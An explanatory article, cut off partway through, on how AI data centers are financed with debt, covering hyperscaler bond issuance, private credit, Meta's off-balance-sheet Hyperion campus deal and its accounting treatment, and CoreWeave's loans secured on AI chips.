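# Could debt-financed AI data centers lead to zombie lending and pressure to race?

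## Why is AI infrastructure now being built with borrowed money?

AI models run in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them working. A few very large cloud and technology companies, called hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), own or rent most of this capacity. They use some of the computing power themselves and sell the rest, including to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Until about 2024, the hyperscalers paid for most of what they built out of their own earnings. They now borrow heavily, and so do the property developers and the firms that rent chips to them. These companies often borrow through separate legal entities and from lenders that disclose little.

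Heavy debt can change how lenders and borrowers behave when a project disappoints. A lender may keep a failing borrower afloat on lenient terms to avoid admitting that the loan has gone bad, a practice economists call zombie lending. A borrower may keep building because stopping would reveal the losses, or because the lenders would bear most of them. If repayment depends on income from AI, the debts might also push AI developers to release systems sooner than they think prudent. Whether any of this happens depends on who has borrowed, who has lent, and what secures the loans.

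### What the money buys

In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the cost of a typical campus for training AI models. It draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The facility costs roughly $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion. Substations, transmission upgrades and the grid connection add about $0.4 billion. If 70 percent of the capacity serves graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation), at about $40 million per megawatt, the computing equipment costs $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, of which hardware makes up 68 percent, the building 27 percent and power infrastructure 5 percent.

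These shares move with the price of chips. Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, use a rule of thumb of one quarter for the structure and three quarters for the equipment: Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*. Either way, most of the money goes into the part that ages fastest. Faster chips displace GPUs every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth, as Stefan Hepp points out in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

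Lenders have so far avoided much of that problem. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the hyperscalers mostly buy the computing equipment with their own money, while outside debt tends to pay for buildings and power, probably covering 70 to 80 percent of their cost. (Loans against the chips themselves exist and are growing.) Debt's share of the whole AI buildout can therefore look modest even when debt pays for much of a particular building.

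### Why earnings stopped covering the bill

Free cash flow is the money left from a company's operations after it has paid for buildings and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations generated about $32.8 billion and its capital spending was $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow was about minus $2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion and Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, partly because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late.

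The cause is the size of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion that quarter, 84 percent more than a year before. Cloud revenue also grew quickly, by 39 percent at Amazon, 48 percent at Microsoft and 103 percent at Alphabet. A company that pays for a data center now and collects income from it over many years would be expected to have negative free cash flow for a few quarters. (A $5.2 billion European fine also reduced Alphabet's free cash flow.) But the rating agency S&P expects free cash flow across the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by about 2029.

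Bonds have filled much of the gap. According to Hepp, the hyperscalers issued an average of $28 billion in bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026 alone.

Companies borrow rather than sell new shares, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, because AI share prices swing a lot, the periods when a company can sell stock are short, and new shares dilute the existing owners. Debt also spreads the cost over the years in which the data center earns money. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not support borrowing on this scale alone, Van Nieuwerburgh notes, so they rent capacity from hyperscalers and in effect rely on the hyperscalers' creditworthiness.

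A third option is to build less. Meta could have closed its shortfall for the quarter by cutting capital spending about 6 percent, though Amazon's shortfall is too large to close with such a small cut. Meta's borrowing therefore reflects a decision about how fast to build at least as much as a lack of money. Investors have begun to question that decision, and Meta's shares fell after those results even though earnings looked strong at first glance (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

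### What owners and lenders each stand to lose

An investor can fund a data center as an owner or a lender. Owners hold equity, a claim on whatever is left after everyone else is paid, which has no upper limit and isn't guaranteed. A lender holds debt and is owed interest and repayment of the loan, but gets nothing extra if the project does very well. A borrower that misses a payment or breaks another important term of the loan is in default.

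If a borrower defaults on a secured loan, the lender may seize and sell the collateral, the property pledged to back the loan. An unsecured loan has no collateral, so the lender relies on the borrower's general ability to pay. The hyperscalers' own bonds are mostly unsecured, and buyers accept that because the companies are so profitable. Lenders to a single data center usually rely on that one site and the rent its tenant has promised.

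Take the building and power supply from the example above, worth $2.6 billion together, and suppose that debt covers 75 percent: $1.95 billion from lenders and $0.65 billion from the owner. If the property loses a fifth of its value, the owner's stake falls from $0.65 billion to $0.13 billion, a loss of 80 percent, while the lenders could still get everything back. If the property loses two fifths, the owner has nothing left and the lenders would be $0.39 billion short in a sale. Owners take the first losses and lenders take what is left over. Hepp's stress test shows how far apart the two can be. In a severe sell-off, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders' realized losses come to between $60 billion and $140 billion, something like a hundredth as much. (Hepp offers the scenario as an illustration and attaches no probability to it.)

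A sale would leave the lenders in the example short, but there may be no sale for years. As long as the tenant pays rent, the borrower can pay interest, regardless of what the building is worth. Problems tend to start when the loan falls due. Private loans to AI companies last 4.7 years on average, and few data centers will have earned back their cost by then. Most borrowers will therefore have to refinance, taking out a new loan to repay the old one. If the building is worth less than the debt, no new lender will offer the full amount. The existing lender can then either take the loss or extend the loan and hope to be repaid later.

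### Who lends

Hepp divides the lending by channel. Bond funds, insurers and pension funds hold most of the roughly $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds. Banks are among the main providers of about $250 billion in loans tied to particular projects and data centers. Securities backed by infrastructure and similar assets account for $60 billion. Private credit, which is lending by investment funds and similar non-bank lenders outside the public bond markets, adds about $200 billion. Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent out the computing power, owe about $35 billion secured on chips and other assets.

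That adds up to a little over $1 trillion, which may well be low. The US Federal Reserve estimated in November 2026 that public debt tied to advanced computing alone exceeded $1.1 trillion, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both estimates are careful, but they differ by several hundred billion dollars, probably in large part because Hepp counts the bonds of five companies and the Fed counts debt more broadly.

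The Fed also identified the holders of the riskier slices of data center debt as high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to businesses and raise money from private investors) and other private debt vehicles. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but that figure includes all their dealings with large technology firms, developers, private credit vehicles and electric utilities, so only part of it depends on AI. Banks tend to be among the first lenders repaid. Private credit funds would take losses earlier, and their investors include pension plans and endowments. A pension fund can therefore own a hyperscaler's safe bonds and, through a private fund, a share of the risky loan on a building that the same hyperscaler rents.

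European savers also help fund this borrowing. *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026) describes how US technology companies increasingly sell bonds in euros. The European Central Bank (ECB) has early evidence that insurers and pension funds hold slightly more of these bonds than a neutral portfolio would. ECB President Christine Lagarde told members of the European Parliament that heavy issuance had raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in both dollars and euros (Lagarde, 2026).

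Private credit is harder to interpret. Aldasoro and colleagues found that AI companies had more than $200 billion of private credit loans outstanding in January 2026, up from almost nothing a decade or so earlier. Their share of all private credit loans had risen from under 1 percent to almost 8 percent. The average AI loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million for other loans. AI borrowers paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. The difference was insignificant, and remained so after the economists adjusted for loan terms and for borrowers' age and location.

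They find it puzzling that lenders treat AI companies as ordinary risks while the stock market prices them for extraordinary profits, and they infer that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate future profits. This inference seems a little hasty, because a company with a small chance of enormous success and a fair chance of failure can be worth a lot to its owners and still be an ordinary or worse risk for a lender, who gets no share of the success. Many of the borrowers in the sample are also probably not building data centers at all. The sample consists of firms that the data provider PitchBook files under artificial intelligence, big data and cloud technology, and a $169 million loan would pay for about 2 percent of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.

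The January figure is also becoming outdated. In June 2026 the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone arranged $35 billion of debt in a single deal to buy chips for Anthropic's use. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reported that the ECB's November review lists private credit funds, banks and bond investors among those who lend to data center owners against hyperscalers' promised payments. The review's total, though, is for the payments promised by hyperscalers and other technology firms, which are much larger than the private loans. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) calls AI financing opaque because the companies own stakes in one another and have agreed to buy from and fund one another. The Fed says that private deals make the full amount of debt hard to measure. Hepp describes the $200 billion figure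 for private credit as an estimate too, and it covers infrastructure, whereas the BIS economists' figure covers companies. Private lending to AI has probably grown well past its January level, but nobody has published a confident figure for the increase.

### Spent, promised and predicted

News reports often run together money that companies have paid out, money they have promised and money that analysts expect them to need.

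| Status | What it covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, January to September 2026 | Over $515 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Borrowed | Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | Over $680 billion | Lichtenberg, from the Fed |
| Planned | The same four companies' capital spending for all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
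| Committed | Leases signed but not yet started, at seven technology companies | Over $1 trillion | Lichtenberg, from the Fed |
| Committed | Purchase contracts and guarantees at the same seven | Over $2 trillion | Lichtenberg, from the Fed |
| Committed | Off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Anthropic | Over $4 trillion | Lichtenberg, from the ECB |
| Forecast | Investment to meet hyperscalers' computing needs, 2025 to 2028 | About $2.9 trillion | Van Nieuwerburgh, from Morgan Stanley |
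| Forecast | Private credit to AI companies outstanding in 2030 | $300–600 billion | Aldasoro and colleagues |

Adding these rows together would be a mistake. The Fed's and the ECB's counts of commitments overlap. The Fed's count is also undiscounted, so a dollar due in fifteen years counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. Some of the guarantees may never cost anything. When a developer leases a building to a hyperscaler and borrows against the lease, the building is counted twice, as the hyperscaler's commitment and as the developer's debt.

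Morgan Stanley expected about $800 billion of the debt for 2025 to 2028 to come from private credit and only $200 billion from corporate bonds, but the hyperscalers had already sold more than $200 billion of bonds by the middle of 2026. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that technology companies with strong credit ratings issued most of 2026's advanced-computing debt. So far, more of the borrowing has gone through public markets, where prices move daily, than the forecast implied. Lenders find it much harder to overlook a loss when the loan has a market price.

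### Two questions about incentives

The first question is whether this financing rewards lenders or borrowers for being slow to admit losses. Hepp gives a reason to suspect it does. Private loans seldom trade, lenders can rework them out of public view, and valuations adjust only from time to time, so losses would probably surface slowly. That alone is weak evidence, because some delay is normal in long-term lending, and a lender that gives a sound borrower another year may be acting sensibly. The suspicion holds only if lenders or borrowers gain by putting off a loss they already have good reason to expect.

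The other question is whether the financing rewards building regardless of returns, and so makes companies build more than they otherwise would. Heavy building alone doesn't show this, because a company might keep ordering chips for reasons unrelated to its debts, such as strong demand or fear of a rival.

Zombie lending and pressure to race could each occur without the other. A private credit fund could keep extending the loan on a half-empty data center for years, carry it at full value in its accounts, and never finance another one. That would delay recognition of the loss without causing extra construction, and might even reduce construction because the fund's money would be tied up. A hyperscaler could write down its old chips promptly, report every bad quarter in full, and still borrow for the next campus because its managers feared falling behind.

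## How can a company use a debt-funded data center without reporting the debt?

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes. If a company borrows $27 billion to build a data center, the building and the debt both go on its balance sheet. If someone else borrows the money, builds the data center and rents it to the company, the company's balance sheet may show neither, even though its rent pays the interest. The usual reason for this difference is that a tenant can leave when the lease ends and owe nothing more. Some recent AI deals give the tenant that right, but also guarantee that the lenders will get their money back if the tenant leaves.

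The best-documented of these deals pays for Hyperion, a campus Meta is building in Louisiana. It will draw about 2 gigawatts, ten times as much as the training campus described earlier.

### The Hyperion deal

Meta owned the project outright until October 2025, when it formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm known for private credit. According to Meta (2025), the funds took 80 percent of the venture and Meta kept 20 percent. Each side agreed to pay its share of the development costs, a total of about $27 billion for the buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, the funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion.

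Debt supplies nearly all of the money. Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle (SPV, a separate legal entity set up to own one project and borrow against it), sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58 percent interest and fall due in 2049. Funds run by the bond manager Pimco put in about $18 billion, according to Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Van Nieuwerburgh sets the debt against a total investment of about $30 billion, which makes the project roughly 90 percent debt. Meta's own figure at the end of 2025 was 25 percent. On Van Nieuwerburgh's numbers, the Blue Owl funds paid only about $2.5 billion of their own for 80 percent of the campus. (Their $7 billion contribution was larger probably because it included some of the bond money.)

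Published descriptions of the ownership differ. Van Nieuwerburgh calls the joint venture Beignet, whereas S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* describes Beignet as financing "its partnership" with Meta, which suggests that Beignet is a vehicle on Blue Owl's side. Either way, Beignet owes the bondholders, and Meta owes the venture rent and possibly a guarantee payment. The bondholders have no general recourse to Meta, meaning they cannot claim on it simply because Beignet cannot pay, so they depend on what Meta has promised in its contracts.

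Meta is the data center's only tenant, under four-year leases that begin in 2029. It can renew them four times, until 2049, when the bonds fall due. Rent for the first four years totals about $12.3 billion, or $3.1 billion a year. According to *Study*, by the investment newsletter findvalue23, Meta must pay the full rent from June 2029 even if construction is late (it would get credits back gradually), and it must cover any costs beyond 105 percent of the budget. So the lenders carry little of the risk that the project runs late or over budget.

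At each renewal date, Meta can leave all or part of the campus. To make that acceptable to lenders, it gave a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to pay the difference if a building is worth less than an agreed amount when the tenant leaves. The agreed amount starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, until about 2045, when Meta makes its last choice about whether to renew. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

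S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026), which advised on the financing, places Hyperion among deals whose rating follows the tenant's credit because the tenant backs the rent payments. The project would not earn that rating on its own. Schmedders reports an estimate that the project will have only $1.12 available for every $1 due on the debt.

### What happens when a lease ends

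Some of the bond principal will still be outstanding at every renewal date (Global Finance, *Private Credit Crash Fears Are Overstated*, 2026). If the venture repaid the bonds in equal yearly instalments over the 20 years of leases, it would still owe about $24 billion in 2033, when the first leases end. Suppose also that the guaranteed amount has fallen to $25 billion by then. These illustrative figures treat the venture and Beignet as one borrower and ignore selling costs.

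| In 2033 | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Owners are left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta renews | About $12 billion in rent over four more years | Interest and instalments, out of the rent | The campus, with a tenant |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $26 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $2 billion |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $10 billion | $15 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |

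If the campus sells after losing most of its value, the bondholders lose nothing because Meta bears the loss, much as it would have if it had owned the campus.

This works only if Meta makes the guarantee payment. Without it, the bondholders in the last row would be $14 billion short. A sum of this size is very unlikely to bankrupt Meta, but Meta might dispute the bill because the guarantee applies only under certain conditions. In March 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel warned clients that such a deal could lead to lawsuits over who bears the loss, according to Global Finance. The firm also noted that converting an AI data center to other uses is expensive, so a campus that Meta no longer wanted might attract few buyers.

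The guarantee also affects whether Meta stays. Suppose the campus is worth $10 billion in both 2033 and 2037, and the guaranteed amount in 2037 is $21 billion. Leaving in 2033 would cost Meta $15 billion. Renewing once and leaving in 2037 would cost $23 billion, made up of $12 billion in rent and an $11 billion guarantee payment. The four extra years would therefore cost Meta only $8 billion more, a third less than the rent. This saving would disappear if the campus lost another $4 billion of value by 2037. Meta might reasonably stay in a campus that it would not rent at full price, and everyone involved could delay finding out what the campus is worth. Staying would still be an ordinary commercial decision, since Meta would be paying its rent in full.

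### Why Meta does not report the debt

Consolidation means adding another entity's assets and debts to a company's own accounts. If Meta consolidated the Hyperion venture, the campus and the venture's obligations would appear on Meta's balance sheet. Under the US rule, ASC 810, a company must consolidate a vehicle like this if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's economic performance and a potentially significant share of its gains or losses. Owning only 20 percent does not by itself determine whether the company must consolidate.

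Meta clearly has the economic exposure. In its first-quarter 2026 report, Meta (2026) puts its maximum loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. This is the sum of its investment so far ($2.37 billion), the first leases, its remaining share of the construction costs and the full guarantee. The decision not to consolidate therefore depends on whether Meta has power over the venture.

Meta argues that it does not control the decisions that most affect the venture, which it says are those about finding new tenants for the campus or selling it. This argument has some merit, because the rent is set by contract while Meta stays, so the venture's results will not vary much. If Meta leaves, they could vary enormously, depending on how well the owners sell or re-lease the buildings.

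The weakness is that nobody can make those decisions unless Meta leaves, and only Meta can decide to leave. Meta also manages the construction and the property, and its guarantee would cover most of the loss if the project went badly. A reader could accept every fact in Meta's account and still think that Meta, as the tenant, has the most important power. The auditor, EY, approved the accounts without qualification but listed Meta's accounting decision as a critical audit matter, a label that US auditors must attach to material items that required especially difficult judgment. EY called its task "especially challenging", according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in a capital markets trade publication. The column rightly adds that the label marks a close call and is not an accusation.

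Leases follow a different rule, ASC 842. A tenant records a lease when it begins, which is when the landlord makes the building available. Before then, the commitment appears only in the notes to the accounts. Companies treat most contracts for future purchases the same way. For example, a manufacturer that signs a ten-year electricity contract does not record ten years of bills as debt that day. So Meta will report no liability for Hyperion's rent until 2029, although it has already promised to pay.

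In 2029, Meta will have to record the first four years of rent, discounted to its value at that date. It must include later periods only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. Rent for 20 years at the same rate would total about $62 billion, so the recorded amount depends heavily on how many years Meta counts. Even that amount will be listed separately from Meta's bonds and loans, because Meta classes these as operating leases, which many common measures of debt leave out.

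ASC 460, the general US accounting rule on guarantees, requires a company to record the fair value of most guarantees when it gives them. But a tenant's guarantee of the building it rents generally falls under the lease rules, which count only the amounts the tenant will probably owe. Meta judges that a payment is not probable, so it records nothing.

Reporting under international standards, which most large economies outside the United States use, would probably make little difference before 2029. IFRS 16 also keeps leases off the balance sheet until they begin, and it applies the same "reasonably certain" test to renewals. But it requires tenants to include whatever they *expect* to pay under a residual value guarantee, so a likely payment might appear on the balance sheet somewhat sooner. IFRS 10, the international rule on consolidation, also judges control by both power and exposure to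 gains and losses, so an auditor would face much the same argument about who controls Hyperion.

### Is one of the two obligations certain to fall due?

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the accounts understate Meta's commitments because Meta records neither the future leases nor the guarantee, "even though one of these two liabilities is certain to materialize". Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of a talk he gave, repeats this criticism, which is nearly right.

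That claim is too strong as stated. Meta will either renew or leave, but it owes nothing if it leaves and the campus is worth more than the guaranteed amount. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) reports that S&P valued the guarantee at zero when it assessed the deal, because an outside appraisal put the campus well above the guaranteed amount.

That appraisal is not very reassuring. It dates from 2025 or earlier, years before the campus will be complete, and Meta cannot leave until 2033. More importantly, Meta is most likely to leave when demand for computing is weak or newer buildings are much better, and the campus would then probably sell for a low price. If demand is strong, Meta will probably want to stay. It could leave a valuable campus for other reasons, such as moving its work to sites it owns, but that is the least likely case.

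The accounting tests also apply to each outcome separately. Suppose, using invented odds, that Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing and owing $12 billion, a 15 percent chance of leaving and owing nothing, and a 25 percent chance of leaving and owing $15 billion. Renewal is not reasonably certain and a guarantee payment is not probable, so Meta would properly record neither. But it has an 85 percent chance of owing at least $12 billion, and its average cost across the three cases is about $11 billion. The rules leave out this large obligation because nobody yet knows which form it will take. Van Nieuwerburgh's criticism is right on this point, although its wording is too strong.

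Whichever of the two obligations Meta chooses in 2033, it also owes the first four years of rent. If it left then and the campus sold for a low price, it would have paid both the $12.3 billion in rent and the guarantee.

### Why pay extra?

Meta could have borrowed the money more cheaply itself. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Beignet's interest rate was at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta bears that cost through the rent. The summary of the talk gives a gap of 1.2 points. If the venture repays in equal instalments, one point comes to a little over $4 billion and 1.2 points to a little over $5 billion, so the estimates roughly agree. Investors also seem to have bought the bonds at a low price. The *Hyperion irony* column reports that the price rose by about ten points when trading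 began, a gain of roughly $2.7 billion on the whole issue.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta wants to keep looking like a software company. Investors pay more for each dollar of profit at a fast-growing business with few physical assets than at one that owns a lot of infrastructure. If the deal protects even a small part of Meta's share price, the benefit could far exceed $5 billion. This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because it assumes that investors react to the balance sheet and overlook the notes to the accounts, where Meta describes the whole arrangement.

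Meta's stated reasons are speed and flexibility. The flexibility has some value, because Meta can leave part of the campus and cap its loss at the guaranteed amount. But a company that owned the campus could also sell it, and the guarantee leaves Meta with most of the risk of a low price. The right to leave looks worth much less than $5 billion, because Meta would have to pay in the same cases where it wanted to leave. Meta also had little need to disguise its borrowing, since its debts were small for a company of its size. That makes the concern for valuation (or for its credit rating, when it expected to borrow much more) the more likely motive.

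### The commitments are public

Defenders of these deals can argue that Meta has hidden nothing. Its quarterly report gives the lease commitment, the guarantee, the reasons for not consolidating and the maximum loss. It also lists $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun in March 2026 and $237.67 billion of other contracts that Meta cannot cancel. Professional investors read these notes, and rating agencies can add the commitments to a company's debt whatever the accounting rules require.

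Rating agencies do make such adjustments, but they disagree about whether Meta's guarantee in this deal counts as debt. S&P, which Beignet hired to analyze the deal, adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee. Moody's, which did not rate the bonds, published a critical opinion in February 2026. David Gonzales, one of the two analysts who wrote it, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". Moody's said it was ready to make its own adjustments, case by case.

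In October 2026, S&P's head of digital infrastructure, Mark Habib, told reporters that there was probably "more (debt) out there that we are not seeing" (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). He explained that S&P may not know about a liability if the hyperscaler does not report it and S&P does not rate the deal that creates it. In November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that this opacity can make a sell-off worse when investors lose confidence, because "it is hard to know where risk resides" (reported by Lichtenberg).

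The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, has apparently taken no public position on Meta's treatment of Hyperion. *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* (Jenkins) reports that William Edick, a securities lawyer in Washington, asked the SEC in July 2026 for any correspondence about it, but his request doesn't show that any exists. On a related question, SEC staff agreed in August 2026 that data center deals fall outside the rule that normally makes firms keep part of the risk when they package loans into securities. The staff's letter has no legal force, but lawyers say it lets the sponsors of such deals hold less equity (Stan (2026), in *Data centre securitisation*). Pressure to change the accounting may come from accountants instead. Mark Koziel, the head of the American Institute of CPAs, told Global Finance of plans to discuss the accounting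 rules with the board that writes them.

### How much is off the balance sheet?

Moody's counted $969 billion of data center lease commitments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, twice as much as a year earlier. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) reports that $662 billion of this was for leases that had not yet begun. Van Nieuwerburgh cites the same figures as roughly $970 billion and $660 billion.

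Both figures are now out of date. A later Moody's report found that unstarted leases at the same five companies passed $1 trillion during 2026, and that their guarantees grew from $51 billion to $137 billion (杨, *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍*). Including purchase contracts, the total was about $2.8 trillion, up from $350 billion in 2023. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) has the most recent count, with about $1.3 trillion in unstarted leases in November. If that newsletter counted the same way as Moody's, the amount has almost doubled in under a year.

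Most of this has little to do with structures like Hyperion's. The first Hyperion leases make up about 7 percent of Meta's unstarted leases. The rest are contracts for data centers, space in shared facilities and network equipment, and many will move onto the balance sheet within a year or two as the buildings open. Moody's notes that some commitments will never lead to cash payments.

However, the counts are too low in one way, because they include only the years a tenant has committed to. According to IFR, initial leases on data centers used to last 10 to 15 years, and some now last only four. If a hyperscaler signs for four years with options to renew, the count includes only four years of rent, even if the lenders made a 20-year loan because they expect the tenant to stay. A move to shorter leases with guarantees could therefore reduce reported commitments without changing the buildings,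 the loans or the likely payments.

### Copies and variations

Meta has since arranged a deal very similar to Hyperion, although IFR's column had doubted that Hyperion would become a template, because the next company's auditor might not approve such borderline accounting. Funds run by BlackRock own 80 percent of a campus in El Paso, Texas, Meta owns 20 percent, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in bonds to help build it, Schmedders reports. S&P lowered its outlooks on Beignet and Sopaipilla along with its outlook on Meta, which makes sense only if both vehicles' debts depend mainly on Meta.

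Bonds for a data center that Blue Owl financed for Oracle trade for less than Beignet's, according to Global Finance, partly because Oracle does not back them and partly because the building's final user is OpenAI, whose finances are weaker. If that is correct, Oracle has a smaller unrecorded obligation than Meta, and the bondholders carry more of the risk that the building loses its value. Oracle also has much less room to give guarantees. S&P cut its rating in July 2026 to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

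### A late liability or a late loss?

When a tenant records a lease, it adds a liability and an asset of about the same size, the right to use the building, so its debts rise but its net worth stays roughly the same. Leaving the lease off the balance sheet therefore doesn't usually hide a loss. Until 2029, the main effect of the Hyperion deal is to make Meta look less indebted. Meta had $58.75 billion of its own bonds outstanding in March 2026, and borrowing Beignet's $27.3 billion itself would have increased that total by nearly half.

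The guarantee is different because a payment under it would buy Meta nothing. With the invented odds above, a one-in-four chance of paying $15 billion is an average loss of about $3.8 billion, but Meta's accounts would show zero. They could still show zero as the campus lost most of its value, until a payment became probable, perhaps shortly before a renewal date. If Meta owned the campus outright, it might have to record an impairment well before then, writing down the campus because it could no longer recover the stated value. As a 20 percent owner, it would report only its share of the venture's losses in the meantime. The structure can therefore delay the reporting of a loss as well as a liability, but only if the campus falls in value, and there is no sign yet that Hyperion has.

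Meta could absorb even its maximum exposure of $46 billion, which equals a little over four months of the cash its operations generate. Holders of Meta's ordinary bonds have the most reason to care about the guarantee, because any payment under it would come out of the same cash that repays them. The reported ratio of debt to assets does not reflect the guarantee. Bondholders can find it in the notes to the financial statements, but they cannot tell whether it will cost anything, because Meta's quarterly report includes neither a current appraisal of the campus nor the odds that Meta will leave.

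Beignet's bondholders are in a better position to notice trouble because their bonds trade. The price can fall as soon as other investors begin to doubt Meta or the campus, even if the accounts of both look sound.

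## How do loans secured on AI chips work?

Hyperion's lenders rely on a tenant's promises about a building. Chips age much faster than buildings, so lenders who take chips as collateral rely mainly on the customers who have agreed to rent the computing power. The neocloud CoreWeave is the best-documented such borrower, because it files its loan agreements with the SEC. In August 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion from a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone. According to Quartz, this was the first loan secured on Nvidia's H100 chips. By September 2026 CoreWeave owed about $17.6 billion on seven chip-backed loans.

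Each is a delayed-draw term loan (DDTL). The lenders commit a sum in advance, and the borrower draws it in stages as it buys and installs chips. CoreWeave numbers its loans from DDTL 1.0 to DDTL 5.5.

### From the customer's payment to the lender

CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) contains the terms of two loans secured on AI chips, DDTL 2.0 and 2.1. The borrower is a wholly owned subsidiary that may do little except own chips and serve the customer contracts pledged to the lenders. CoreWeave, the parent, buys the chips and sells them to the subsidiary, which pays with the lenders' money.

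Customers' payments go into an account pledged to the lenders. Each quarter, the bank holding the account pays fees first, then interest, then the principal due, then some running costs. Whatever remains goes into a reserve account, and the parent company can take it out only if the subsidiary meets the lenders' conditions. If one loan has a shortfall, surplus cash from the other must help cover it.

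How much CoreWeave can borrow depends on who rents the chips. DDTL 2.0 finances up to 90 percent of the equipment cost when the customer has an investment-grade credit rating (rating agencies think it unlikely to default), and up to 60 percent when it does not. DDTL 2.1 finances up to 90 percent for equipment serving Microsoft and 75 percent for OpenAI. The interest rate varies even more with the customer. On DDTL 2.0, CoreWeave pays 6 or 6.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing, on loans tied to investment-grade customers, and 13 points above it on the rest. Renting to a weaker company doesn't make the chips twice as risky, so most of that gap must be a charge for the customer's credit.

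Credit ratings also depend on the customer. DDTL 4.0, reportedly secured on contracts with Meta, received an A3 from Moody's and was the first chip-backed loan rated investment grade, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on it. DDTL 5.0 serves two customers, apparently OpenAI and the smaller developer Cohere, based on Quartz's account. CoreWeave (2026) announced ratings of Ba2 and BB+ for that loan, both below investment grade.

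The balances and most of the guarantees in the table below come from *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, a comparison of all seven loans by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). The margins on the later loans come from CoreWeave's announcement of the loan for DDTL 3.0, its first-quarter results for DDTL 4.0, its *Credit Agreement* (2026) for DDTL 5.0, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) for DDTL 5.5. The table omits the oldest loan, DDTL 1.0, which had $1.1 billion left to repay.

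| Loan | Margin over SOFR, in points | How repayments are set | Owed, September 2026 | Does the parent guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 2.0 | 6.00 to 13.00 | Quarterly, by contract cash | $2.8 billion | Yes |
| DDTL 2.1 | 4.25 | Quarterly, by contract cash, with a minimum | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| DDTL 3.0 | 4.00 | Monthly, fixed schedule | $2.3 billion | For one of its two borrowers |
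| DDTL 4.0 | 2.25 (floating-rate part) | Monthly, fixed schedule | $4.6 billion | Only in a limited way |
| DDTL 5.0 | 4.50 | Monthly, fixed schedule | $2.7 billion | Yes |
| DDTL 5.5 | 5.50 | Monthly, fixed schedule | $1.6 billion | Yes |

CoreWeave calls DDTL 4.0 "non-recourse", and Cape Fear Advisors counts it as the only loan the parent does not guarantee. However, CoreWeave (2026) filed a "Limited Guarantee" with that loan. Such guarantees usually cover narrow promises, such as finishing an installation, rather than repayment of the whole debt.

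### Two ways of setting repayments

Under DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, the subsidiary must repay enough each quarter to pass both of two tests. First, the cash still due under the customer contracts must be at least 1.40 times the remaining scheduled interest and principal. Second, the loan must be no larger than the permitted share of the chips' purchase price after depreciation, which is spread evenly over six years.

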